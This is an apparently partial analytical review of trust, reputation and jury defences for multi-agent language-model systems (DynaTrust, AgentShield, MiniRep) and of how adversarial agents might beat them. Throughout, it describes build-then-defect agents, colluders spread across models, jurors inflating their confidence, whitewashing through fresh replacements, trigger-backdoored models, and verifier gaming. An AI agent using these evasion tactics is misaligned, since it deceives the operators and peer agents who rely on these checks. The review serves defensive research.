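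In a run of 100 turns with 20 attacks, the compromised agent's trust score dropped after each attack and partly recovered in between. It fell below the removal threshold only at turn 69. The drops show that the audit was detecting attacks long before the system removed the agent, so the group relied on inspection for most of the run.

### What the record adds to inspection

Li and colleagues tested DynaTrust in four existing multi-agent frameworks, each with five models, including GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V3. The teams worked on programming tasks from HumanEval, with one attack for every five tasks. The attacks were based on AdvBench, a collection of requests for harmful content. Some of the agents that wrote code were adversarial. They behaved normally until a trigger appeared, then passed harmful instructions or code to the others.

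Every agent starts with a score of 1, so the adversaries did not have to build up trust, and they did not wait for a valuable moment to misbehave. They tried to spread harmful content rather than win an argument for a wrong answer. The test therefore covers an agent that switches between good and bad behaviour, but not a persuasive adversary in a debate.

Li and colleagues also ran DynaTrust with some parts switched off. The first four rows of the table are averages over the twenty combinations of framework and model. The last row shows a separate "zero-trust" version, which isolates an agent after one failed check.

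| Version | Attacks blocked | Harmless tasks flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Fast auditor only | 7.0% | 1.3% |
| Jury only | 40.5% | 14.9% |
| Everything except trust updates | 80.2% | 6.6% |
| Full DynaTrust | 92.3% | 2.4% |
| Zero-trust | 94.8% | 15.3% |

The paper reports a defence rate above 86% in every case, but its results include a rate of 85.4% for DeepSeek-V3 in the AutoGen framework. These rates exclude the roughly 7% of attacks that the models refused on their own.

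Updating the trust scores raised the share of blocked attacks from 80.2% to 92.3%, so most of the protection was there without updates. The updates still prevented about three fifths of the attacks that succeeded without them, and nearly two thirds of the false alarms.

It is unclear how much of this comes from the weighted vote. If trust stays at 1, no agent can fall below 0.3, so switching off the updates should also switch off isolation and replacement. The third row is also puzzling. The auditor alone blocked 7% of attacks and the jury alone blocked 40.5%. If each caught the same attacks in combination as it did alone, together they would block at most 47.5%, but the version that combines them blocked 80.2%. That version may still have isolated agents by some other rule, or the jury may have worked differently when combined with the auditor.

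The zero-trust version of DynaTrust, which removes agents instantly without considering their history, blocked slightly more attacks than the full version but flagged far more harmless work. In a batch of 500 programming tasks and 100 attacks, its rates would mean about two more blocked attacks and 65 more false alarms. Its teams completed 66.5% of their programming tasks, compared with 84.9% under full DynaTrust and 85.4% with no defence. In this test, tracking agents' history helped mainly by letting the system forgive occasional errors.

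### The missing equal vote

Neither system was compared with a version of itself that used equal votes. The nearest comparison for DynaTrust is with AgentShield, an earlier defence (Wang, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) that blocked 48.7% of the attacks in tests by Li and colleagues.

AgentShield concentrates its checks on influential agents. A few small models, called sentries, check a message first, and it passes if all of them approve. If any sentry objects, a committee of larger models decides by majority vote. Votes are therefore equal, but AgentShield also differs from DynaTrust in other ways that could explain the gap. In particular, Wang and colleagues selected only 30% of the agents as critical in their tests, and checked the messages leading to them. AgentShield also uses recent audit results to choose which agents to check, so its audits depend on history more than Li and colleagues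 suggest when they call them stateless.

In their own tests, Wang and colleagues had six working agents, one of them malicious, answer questions while five auditors supervised them. The attacks lowered accuracy by an average of 21.4 points, and AgentShield restored 19.8 of them, a recovery of 92.5%. That figure is for accuracy, while the 48.7% is the share of attacks blocked on a different task, so the two results do not contradict each other. A fair test of DynaTrust's weights would keep its auditor, jury and isolation rule but give every juror one vote.

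SentinelNet combines a score for messages with an equal vote. Feng and Pan determined the group's answer by majority vote after each round, so any benefit comes from controlling what the voters read. They did not compare this with an equal vote on the agents' first answers, which would have avoided persuasion without a detector.

### Removal or a lower weight?

Removing an agent is drastic if its score may be wrong. A milder alternative is to tell the other agents how far to trust it. *Don't Trust Stubborn Neighbors* (Abedini, Mavali and colleagues, 2026) presents a mathematical model of this approach and an experiment.

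In their model, each honest agent's final opinion is a mixture of its original belief and the opinions around it. Let ψ be the share that comes from others and w the share of attention that goes to an attacker that never changes its mind. If everyone reads everyone, the attacker's share of an honest agent's final opinion is

ψw / (1 − ψ(1 − w))

With ψ = 0.8, an attacker that gets 20% of the attention determines 44% of the final opinion. Cutting its share of attention to 5% reduces its influence to 17%, and cutting it to 1% reduces its influence to 4%. The attacker's influence is larger than the attention it gets because honest agents repeat its claims to one another. Reducing an attacker's weight therefore works as well as removing it (w = 0) only if the new weight is very low. When fitted to ten rounds of real debate, the model explained 85% to 98% of the variation in the agents' beliefs,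 depending on the language model and task.

In the experiment, agents discussed multiple-choice questions on common sense and on choosing software tools. The system's operator scored the agents' first answers for correctness. Each message then carried its sender's trust score, and the agents had instructions to follow the most trusted side instead of the majority. In the "warm-up" version, the scores came from ten practice questions and never changed afterwards. An adaptive attacker answered these ten correctly and then argued for wrong answers. For questions that all the honest agents got right without an attacker, the table shows the percentage of their initially correct answers that had become wrong by the end.

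| Attacker and trust scores | Ministral 3 14B | Qwen3 235B | GPT-5 mini | GPT-OSS 120B | MiniMax M2.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always attacks, no scores | 49 | 22 | 19 | 9 | 10 |
| Always attacks, warm-up scores | 21 | 3 | 2 | 2 | 5 |
| Adaptive, warm-up scores | 78 | 61 | 83 | 95 | 46 |
| Adaptive, warm-up scores with later checks | 36 | 8 | 35 | 15 | 17 |

The scores worked well with every model when the attacker had a bad record. But when the attacker had behaved well for just ten questions, they were much worse than no scores. With GPT-OSS, the attacker's success rose from 9% to 95%. The experiment directly measured a build-then-defect attack, and the damage came through persuasion, since votes were not weighted.

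When the system checked a random fifth of the later questions and updated trust, the attack succeeded less often, but with three of the five models it still did more harm than when the agents saw no scores. On average, four questions pass before the first check. Abedini and colleagues note that their attacker knew which questions were practice, a worst case.

Hiding the scores from the agents and using them only to filter messages would remove this extra persuasive power, but a filter based only on history would still let a trusted attacker's messages through. The filter also has to check the current message, as SentinelNet and DynaTrust do. Similarly, Zhang and colleagues' MiniRep takes current answers into account when setting voting weights.

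### A trusted juror with full confidence

DynaTrust's jury is also vulnerable to inflated self-reported confidence. Suppose three jurors have equal trust, and the system blocks an instruction if the weighted risk exceeds one half. Two honest jurors vote to block a harmful instruction, each with a confidence of 0.45, and an adversary votes to pass it with a confidence of 1. The weighted risk is 0.9/1.9, or about 0.47, so the instruction goes through. If the votes had counted equally, the jury would have blocked it two to one.

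Honest jurors that see a serious risk may be more confident than this, in which case a lone adversary loses. Two adversaries on a jury of five can win more easily, because they only need the three honest jurors' confidence to average below two thirds. The instructions sent to a jury include every one the fast auditor found ambiguous, and honest jurors have good reason to report doubt about those.

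A dishonest juror also risks little, because the update rule bases trust on the instructions an agent sends and doesn't lower it for a bad vote. If the jury lets an accomplice's harmful instruction through, the accomplice gains trust, since the system records the instruction as safe. Li and colleagues acknowledge that their method assumes most jurors are honest, and that a coordinated group could dominate the jury for one subject.

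AgentShield is less vulnerable to a single corrupt member. A dishonest sentry cannot pass a harmful message if another sentry objects, and each arbiter has one vote, however confident it is. Wang and colleagues tested this with one of the five auditors working for the attacker. On common-sense questions, accuracy stayed at 88% to 91%. With defences that relied on one central auditor, accuracy fell to between 49% and 60% when that auditor was corrupt, lower than the 65% to 69% of a group with no defence. However, AgentShield's figures match those from the test without a corrupt auditor to two decimal places, so they may not come from separate runs.

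DynaTrust could give an equal vote to every juror that meets a minimum level of trust. It could also keep a separate score for each agent's jury votes and update it whenever a later test shows whether an instruction was safe or harmful.

### A replacement with a clean record

When DynaTrust isolates an agent, a replacement keeps the team working by taking over the agent's role, abilities and connections, but not its memory. In the 100-turn run, the new agent reached a trust score of about 0.95 within three turns, and it blocked an attack at turn 89.

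Discarding the memory is a good remedy if the memory was the problem, for example because the agent had read a planted instruction, but it does nothing if the fault lies in the underlying model. If a model learned in training to misbehave when it meets a certain trigger, a replacement agent running on the same model will react the same way. Li and colleagues created their adversaries by assigning some agents a malicious role, so their experiment does not show what happens when every copy of the model is compromised.

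In that case, replacing an agent would have the same effect as a whitewashing attack, because it would give the attacker a fresh reputation. With Ψ = 10 and ω = 1, a new agent whose trust of 1 rests on a single good report would drop to 1/11, or 0.09, after one detected attack. The system would then replace it with another copy that has a trust of 1. The model could attack repeatedly, losing an agent each time but regaining its trust with the next copy. The new copy could also serve on juries immediately if its role fitted, with as much weight as an agent that has worked honestly for a hundred turns.

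A replacement that inherited its predecessor's trust score of 0.226 would already be below the isolation threshold, so passing on the old score would not work. Starting the replacement at a newcomer's 0.5 and keeping it off juries until it has a record would limit the damage. Using a different model would help more, if that model does not share the fault.

The group could score each underlying model as well as each agent. If it removed three agents that ran on the same model, it would then trust the next agent on that model less. But if an attacker corrupted one agent's memory and the model's score fell as a result, honest agents on the same model would lose trust too. The system would need to find out whether the fault lay in the model or in the individual agent before deciding which score to lower.

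## MiniRep, a test of reputation voting against agents that defect and collude

MiniRep combines each agent's record with a check of its current answer, so a trusted agent can lose its influence on the first task it attacks. Zhang and colleagues compared it with a plain majority vote and several older reputation scores, using agents that colluded and agents that earned trust before attacking. MiniRep changes only the decide phase, so a group could debate beforehand, though the agents in the tests did not.

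### From an answer to a voting weight

MiniRep handles each task in five steps:

1. It rates the quality of every answer and looks for signs of an attack.
2. It takes each agent's historical weight, which comes from its record, and adjusts it for the quality and risk of the current answer.
3. It limits the total weight of agents that run on the same model.
4. It picks some of the agents (seven out of ten in the tests) and takes a weighted vote among them.
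5. It updates the records once the group's answer is final.

The quality rating in step 1 has two sources. Public support is a number between 0 and 1 that mostly reflects how many other agents agree, counting agents on the same model as one source. The other source is a verifier, a small language model (Qwen2.5 with 1.5 billion parameters) that estimates the probability that an answer is correct. Neither uses the true answer. For a properly formatted answer, quality is

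q = support + 0.75 · (verifier − support)

so the verifier counts for three quarters of the rating. If support is at least 0.80 and the verifier gives a lower number, its share drops to 64%. Zhang and colleagues intend this to stop one low verdict from overriding strong support, but the protection is weak. An answer with a support of 0.85 that the verifier rates at 0.10 still gets a quality of only 0.37.

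A separate detector, a very small neural network, estimates whether an answer is part of an attack. Its inputs include disagreement with the group, unusual length, and phrases used to fake a consensus or override instructions. MiniRep blocks an answer if the combined results from the detector and the verifier are suspicious enough, but in a group of ten it can flag at most three agents per task.

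The historical weight depends on an agent's average quality q and the average e of the verifier's estimates. Leaving aside recent changes and penalties for suspicious behaviour, it is proportional to

(e + 0.03)⁶ · (q + 0.03)³

These powers make the weights rise steeply with the averages. An agent with averages of 0.8 gets 12 times the weight of one with averages of 0.6, whereas weights proportional to the averages would give it 1.3 times the weight. A few trusted defectors can therefore outvote a much larger honest group, and MiniRep relies on its check of the current answer to stop them.

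### A defector on the circle problem

In the earlier example of the circle x² − 6x + y² + 2y = 9, seven honest agents correctly give the centre as (3, −1) and three adversarial agents give (3, 1). Suppose each adversarial agent has a historical weight of 1 after a long run of good answers, and each honest agent has 0.3. A vote based only on these weights would return the wrong answer by 3.0 to 2.1.

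Now follow one of the defectors, agent D, through MiniRep's steps. Suppose its answer has a support of 0.30 and the verifier rates it at 0.10, which gives a quality of 0.15. If the correct answer has a support of 0.70 and a rating of 0.80, its quality is 0.775. MiniRep multiplies each agent's weight by

e^(3 · (q − median q) − 8 · risk)

where the median covers all the answers to the task. D's low quality alone cuts its weight to 0.15. If the detector then flags the answer, the risk is at least 0.9 and a further penalty divides the weight by 100, so D has practically no vote.

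D loses even if the detector misses it. With a moderate detector score of 0.3, D has a weight of 0.06, while an honest agent with a score of 0.1 has 0.24. The correct answer then leads by 1.7 to 0.2. As long as no more than three of the seven honest agents share a model, all seven rank above the defectors and fill the seven places in the vote.

The outcome depends heavily on the verifier. If it also rated the wrong answer at 0.80, each defector would keep a weight of 0.47, about twice that of an honest agent. The defectors would then take three of the seven places in the vote, and honest agents the other four. The group would return the wrong answer, because the defectors' total weight would be 1.4 and the honest agents' about 1.0. The limit on shared models could widen the gap. If the defectors ran on three different models and the honest agents on three others, the honest agents' total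 weight would be at most 0.8.

### How much three copies should count

MiniRep limits the total weight of m agents on the same model to

largest weight among them · (1 + 0.15 · (√m − 1))

Three equal agents together count as 1.11 agents, and ten count as 1.32. This keeps an operator from gaining much voting weight by registering the same model many times.

Measurements of shared errors support a limit of this size. In *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models*, Fortuna and Bertalanič (2026) collected 2.5 million answers from 15 open models to questions that ask for rough numerical estimates. Averaging the answers of thirty agents on one model reduced the error by a median of only 1.7%, because all thirty tended to miss in the same direction. The thirty agents were worth about 1.1 independent ones.

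Fortuna and Bertalanič measured a correlation of 0.906, which would make three agents on the same model equivalent to 1.07 independent agents. *Multi-agent Scaling Across Disjunctive and Compensatory Tasks* (2026) reports correlations between 0.53 and 0.97, which would make three agents equivalent to between 1.02 and 1.46 independent ones. MiniRep's 1.11 is within that range.

However, agents on different models aren't independent either. In the estimation experiment, their errors had a correlation of 0.591, so three agents on three models would be worth about 1.4 independent ones, but MiniRep lets them count as three. It also treats Qwen-Max, Qwen-Plus and Qwen-Flash as unrelated, although *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* found that models from the same company share more wrong answers. Models from different companies can also make the same mistakes. In that study, a Google model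 and one from the company Writer, which have no publicly known connection, chose the same option on 99.9% of the questions that both got wrong.

Colluders can exploit this difference by spreading across models. If seven honest agents run on one model, three colluders run on three others, and all ten have equal weights before the limit, the honest agents together count as at most 1.25 votes and the colluders as 3. A majority vote would return the honest agents' answer by seven to three.

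The limit also requires the group to know which model each agent uses. Zhang and colleagues argue that a managed registry can provide this information, and cite ERC-8004. But Xiong and colleagues found that only 3% to 15% of agents registered under that standard, depending on the blockchain, had a valid registration file listing at least one service. ERC-8004 also makes an agent's identity a token that its owner can transfer, so an attacker could buy an identity with a good record.

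Even an honest operator may not know which model is answering. *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (2025) describes how a provider could advertise one model and serve a smaller or unrelated one. *Auditor-Assisted Summary-Channel Verification for Hosted LLM Identity Substitution* (2026) reports that checks that rely only on a model's output often miss realistic substitutions. If three supposedly different agents all ran on the same model, MiniRep would give them almost three times their intended weight.

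### Fast falls and slow recovery

MiniRep keeps a recent quality score for each agent, which moves 30% of the way towards a worse result but only 8% towards a better one. If an agent with a score of 0.80 gives an answer with a quality of 0.10, its score drops to 0.59. It then needs 18 answers with a quality of 0.80 to get back above 0.75. This penalises agents that alternate between attacks and good behaviour.

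MiniRep also restricts a flagged agent for the next three tasks. It multiplies the agent's historical weight by 0.007 and its current weight by another 0.02, and picks the agent only after all the unrestricted ones. The effects outlast the restriction, leaving the agent with at most about 2% of its former weight on the fourth task even if it answers perfectly in the meantime.

MiniRep excludes an answer it cannot read from the vote but does not count it as misconduct. If the agent is under a restriction, the task still counts toward completing it, so the agent could shorten its penalty by submitting unreadable answers, although its other marks would remain.

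### Ten agents, three adversaries and seven attacks

Zhang and colleagues tested groups of ten agents, three of them adversarial, on three sets of 100 tasks. The agents labeled the emotions in short texts from GoEmotions, worked on competition math problems from the two hardest levels of MATH, and wrote Python programs for HumanEval Pro.

The agents ran on seven commercial models: three versions of Qwen, and one model each from the GLM, DeepSeek, Kimi and MiniMax families. There were four mixes of strong and weak models and four ways of choosing which agents were adversarial. Each combination faced seven attacks, which makes 112 attack conditions per set of tasks:

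- Random collusion: the adversarial agents all give the same randomly chosen wrong answer.
- Optimised collusion: they search for the wrong answer likely to affect the group's result the most.
- Diverse collusion: they submit different answers that support the same wrong conclusion.
- On-off: they behave honestly for 30 tasks, then attack on all of the remaining 70.
- Adaptive: they also behave honestly for 30 tasks, but then only some of them attack at a time.
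- Arithmetic change: an adversarial agent alters one operation in an honestly produced answer.
- Boundary change: it alters a limit or a fixed value instead.

The last two come from software testing, where engineers insert small faults into programs to see whether their tests catch them. The others adapt attacks on reputation systems from the survey by Hoffman and colleagues. The survey also covers whitewashing and slander, but the experiment includes neither because the agents keep their identities and do not rate one another.

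Every method received the same stored answers, so differences in the results come only from how the methods selected, weighted and combined them. Two of the seven rivals gave equal votes, one to all ten agents and the other to seven chosen at random. The other five scored the agents, favoured the seven with the highest scores and weighted their votes. Single-Metric is a moving average of past quality, and Babylon combines quality, formatting and experience. TrueSkill was designed to rate players of online games. The other two are the Beta score and EigenTrust, which was adapted to work without peer ratings.

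All the reputation methods learned from the verifier's ratings, not from true answers. The other methods received these ratings only after each vote, while MiniRep also used them before the vote.

### What the attacks cost each method

The table shows the average percentage of correct results without and with attacks. The first column counts only answers with exactly the right set of emotion labels, while the second gives partial credit.

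| Method | Emotions, exact | Emotions, partial credit | Mathematics | Programs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Majority vote | 18.50 → 10.71 | 36.42 → 27.89 | 59.25 → 43.75 | 79.50 → 51.75 |
| Seven random agents | 17.50 → 11.04 | 33.63 → 27.76 | 56.25 → 43.48 | 78.75 → 56.13 |
| Single-Metric | 20.25 → 19.04 | 35.81 → 34.14 | 54.75 → 53.85 | 77.50 → 74.69 |
| Babylon | 20.50 → 18.05 | 35.64 → 33.72 | 54.25 → 52.54 | 77.00 → 72.20 |
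| EigenTrust | 17.75 → 12.42 | 35.32 → 28.53 | 56.00 → 42.01 | 76.50 → 77.92 |
| Beta | 21.50 → 19.59 | 35.89 → 34.87 | 55.25 → 54.37 | 76.75 → 73.87 |
| TrueSkill | 20.50 → 17.79 | 35.56 → 33.61 | 51.75 → 48.56 | 77.50 → 71.01 |
| MiniRep | 21.75 → 21.16 | 34.42 → 33.94 | 66.75 → 61.95 | 77.75 → 78.15 |

The majority vote did badly under attack even though honest agents outnumbered adversaries seven to three. Honest agents often made different mistakes, so three matching wrong answers could be the largest bloc.

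This was especially easy with programs, because two correct programs seldom look alike. The "majority vote" for programs picks the highest-scoring one, and part of the score depends on how many agents submitted a program with the same structure. If every program passes the example tests and each honest agent writes its own version, three identical wrong programs get 0.27 points for agreement, while each honest program gets 0.09.

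Simple reputation scores prevented most of this damage. On exact emotion labels, attacks lowered the majority vote's results by 7.8 points but the Beta score's by only 1.9. On programs, the drops were 27.8 points for the majority vote and 2.9 for Beta. Single-Metric did about as well as Beta, so having a record mattered more than the details of the update rule.

Without attacks, however, the majority vote beat all five older reputation methods on mathematics and programs. The Beta score was 4 points lower than the majority vote on mathematics and 2.75 points lower on programs. By these averages, a group would do better with the Beta score than with the majority vote if more than about one run in nine is attacked on programs, or about one in four on mathematics. MiniRep beats the majority vote on programs if more than about one run in sixteen is attacked, and on mathematics it does better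 with or without attacks.

EigenTrust had the most uneven results. It gives no trust to an agent whose bad feedback outweighs the good. The verifier gave low ratings to many answers that were not part of an attack, about 45% in mathematics and 60% in emotion labeling. Many agents, honest or not, therefore probably ended up with no trust, which would leave EigenTrust little basis for choosing among them. On both tasks, adversarial answers got into its vote about 95% of the time, the same as with seven randomly chosen agents. The verifier gave higher ratings to programs, and on those EigenTrust nearly matched MiniRep.

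### Where MiniRep's lead comes from

MiniRep's clearest success is in mathematics, where it scored 61.95% under attack, compared with 54.37% for Beta, the best rival. Its lead was larger without attacks, at 11.5 points. The attacks lowered MiniRep's score by 4.8 points and Beta's by only 0.9, so MiniRep's lead under attack comes from being better at choosing correct answers in general, rather than from resisting the attacks better.

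MiniRep also let more adversarial answers into the vote. On mathematics, at least one entered the vote in 51% of attacked tasks with MiniRep and 31% with Beta. When one did, MiniRep returned an adversarial answer 26% of the time and Beta 41%. MiniRep's protection therefore came more from recognising poor answers than from excluding agents.

The next table shows accuracy on mathematics under attack for each mix of agents.

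| Agents | Majority vote | Beta | MiniRep |
|---|---|---|---|
| All strong | 58.50 | 71.71 | 78.82 |
| Seven strong, three weak | 51.14 | 65.75 | 76.57 |
| Random mix | 36.75 | 43.96 | 56.68 |
| All weak | 28.61 | 36.04 | 35.71 |

With seven strong and three weak agents, MiniRep beat every rival in all 28 attack conditions. In one of these, three agents colluded using different arguments. Two ran on Kimi, the best mathematics model in the group, and one ran on GLM. Under this attack, the majority vote fell from 73% to 53%, Beta from 71% to 54%, and MiniRep from 79% to 73%. MiniRep lost its advantage with weak agents, where it won ten conditions to Beta's seven but had a slightly lower average.

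On emotions, MiniRep differed from its rivals not only in its weights but also in choosing one agent's complete set of labels, while they combined labels from different agents. That may help explain why MiniRep was best at matching the whole set but fell behind Beta when partial answers counted.

MiniRep and EigenTrust differed by only 0.23 points on programs. All 112 conditions use the same 100 tasks, so one task is worth a whole point in any single condition. Zhang and colleagues did not repeat the experiment with newly generated answers, and they say that their win counts do not establish statistical significance.

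### Agents that defect after task 30

Zhang and colleagues report separate results for the two build-then-defect attacks only on programs, with seven strong and three weak agents. The table gives the number of tasks solved out of 100, and the last column compares MiniRep with the best of the seven rivals.

| Who defects, and how | Majority vote | TrueSkill | Beta | EigenTrust | MiniRep | MiniRep's margin |
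|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Higher-ranked, on-off | 45 | 51 | 75 | 78 | 81 | +3 |
| First random choice, on-off | 46 | 64 | 76 | 81 | 82 | +1 |
| Second random choice, on-off | 45 | 56 | 75 | 79 | 82 | +3 |
| Lower-ranked, on-off | 48 | 79 | 80 | 79 | 81 | +1 |
| Higher-ranked, adaptive | 81 | 80 | 78 | 79 | 81 | 0 |
| First random choice, adaptive | 78 | 78 | 78 | 82 | 79 | −3 |
| Second random choice, adaptive | 80 | 77 | 78 | 80 | 83 | +3 |
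| Lower-ranked, adaptive | 81 | 79 | 80 | 80 | 81 | 0 |

MiniRep won five conditions, tied two and lost one, with margins of one to three tasks. Without an attack, the majority vote solved 83 tasks, TrueSkill solved 77, and the other three methods in the table solved 79 each.

The on-off attack badly hurt the majority vote, which doesn't use the record and so kept counting the defectors' votes in full. When the higher-ranked agents defected, 38 of the 70 attacked tasks had worse results under the majority vote than in the run without an attack, compared with 28 under TrueSkill, 6 under Beta, 3 under EigenTrust and 1 under MiniRep.

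TrueSkill's voting weight grows exponentially with an agent's skill rating, so a highly rated defector can dominate the vote. TrueSkill voting solved 79 tasks when the lower-ranked agents defected, but only 51 when the higher-ranked ones did.

The Beta score reacted faster than its long memory would suggest, probably because an agent only has to fall below its rivals to lose its place among the seven. Suppose that after 30 tasks a defector has an average rating of 0.9 and an honest agent 0.8. If the defector then gets 0.5 for every wrong program while the honest agent continues at 0.8, their scores are equal after ten more tasks, when both are still about 0.79.

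The adaptive attack did little damage to any method. Against it, MiniRep solved an average of 81 tasks and the majority vote 80. Lone attackers cannot form a bloc, and the reported rates imply that in three of the four versions, the adversaries attacked on only 37 to 49 of the 70 tasks. Zhang and colleagues chose the active attackers according to MiniRep's state and reused that plan against the other methods, so an attack tailored to the Beta score or the majority vote might have hurt those methods more.

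Thirty tasks is also a short time to build a reputation. The experiments did not test how MiniRep would respond after hundreds of honest answers, or whether an attacker could gain by saving its betrayal for one valuable task.

### Attacks the detector had not seen

Zhang and colleagues trained the verifier and the detector on five of the seven attacks used in the test. They left out the other two, arithmetic and boundary changes, to see whether the system could handle unfamiliar attacks. The table gives MiniRep's average score under attack, with the best rival's score in brackets.

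| Tasks | Five familiar attacks | Arithmetic changes | Boundary changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Emotions, exact | 21.33 (19.76) | 20.94 (20.00) | 20.56 (18.31) |
| Emotions, partial credit | 33.95 (35.06) | 33.97 (35.21) | 33.87 (33.58) |
| Mathematics | 62.05 (54.51) | 61.00 (53.69) | 62.38 (54.31) |
| Programs | 78.19 (77.84) | 78.25 (78.06) | 77.88 (78.19) |

MiniRep did about as well against new attacks as against the five familiar ones, so it had not merely learned to recognize those five. On mathematics, much of this is due to the verifier, which gave low ratings to 98% of adversarial answers under both kinds of attack. A wrong answer can look wrong regardless of how the attacker produced it.

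The flagging system missed most attacks, including familiar ones. It caught about 35% of adversarial answers in mathematics, 25% in emotions and 9% in programs, and wrongly flagged 9%, 12% and 5% of the other answers. If three of ten agents attack, these rates mean that MiniRep would flag more innocent agents than attackers on emotions and programs, so the three-task restriction would fall more often on innocent agents in those two areas. On programs, for example, MiniRep would flag an average of 0.27 attackers and 0.35 innocent agents per task.

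The flagging limit also matches the experiment, since MiniRep can flag at most 30% of agents and exactly 30% were adversarial. The vote has seven places, the same as the number of honest agents, which helps the older reputation methods too. A real group would have to guess how many of its members were adversarial. If five of ten agents were adversaries, at least two would always be among the seven selected, and MiniRep could flag only three of the five.

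### Did the record contribute anything?

MiniRep's advantage on mathematics may come mostly from the verifier. The older scores used the same verifier's ratings as feedback, yet without attacks they did worse than a majority vote. MiniRep was the only method that used the verifier to check an answer before the group committed to it, and it scored 7.5 points higher than the majority vote.

A useful comparison would give every agent the same historical weight and keep the rest of MiniRep unchanged. If that version did as well, the group could drop reputation scores, and with them the risk of an agent earning trust before attacking. Zhang and colleagues compared only complete systems and acknowledge that measuring the learned feedback's contribution would require removing it.

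MiniRep depends on its verifier, which may be biased. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* found that a model acting as judge overrates weaker models, especially those from its own company, because it accepts wrong answers that it would also have given. MiniRep's verifier is a Qwen model, as are three of the seven models it rates. It is unknown whether the verifier favoured them, but any such bias would enter both the current weight and the record.

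The verifier is also less useful when errors are hard to see. It gave low ratings to only 31% of the adversarial programs under familiar attacks, compared with 98% of the adversarial mathematics answers. An attacker that could run the verifier privately could keep rewriting a wrong answer until the answer got a good rating. The experiments did not include such attackers.

### Persuasion and stronger agents

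The experiments do not test a persuasive adversary, because the agents never read one another's answers. The optimised attack searched for whichever wrong answer would do the most damage in the vote, but it could not influence the honest agents' answers.

A debate could weaken both parts of the quality rating. Suppose the three adversaries in the circle problem persuade four honest agents, raising support for the wrong answer to 0.70 and lowering support for the correct one to 0.30. If the verifier still rates the wrong answer at 0.10 and the correct one at 0.80, their qualities are 0.25 and 0.675, and MiniRep can recover the correct answer. If the verifier rates both at 0.50, the wrong answer has the higher quality.

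The verifier may also become less reliable in such a case, since its inputs include how many agents gave each answer and how far the group agrees. It was trained on examples in which the agents could not persuade one another. After a successful deception, its inputs would show a large group agreeing on the wrong answer, and the agents that had resisted would look like outliers.

The results may also not apply to stronger agents. The groups in the MiniRep experiment averaged at most 67% on their harder selection of problems. On Vals AI's *MATH 500*, a related set of mathematics problems, the best models had reached about 96% by January 2026, and Vals AI stopped testing new models on it. If seven honest agents were each right 96% of the time and made independent errors, at least four would be right on 99.99% of tasks, so three colluders would almost never win a majority vote. Reputation would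 then matter mainly on harder tasks, where honest agents still disagree but the verifier would also be less reliable.
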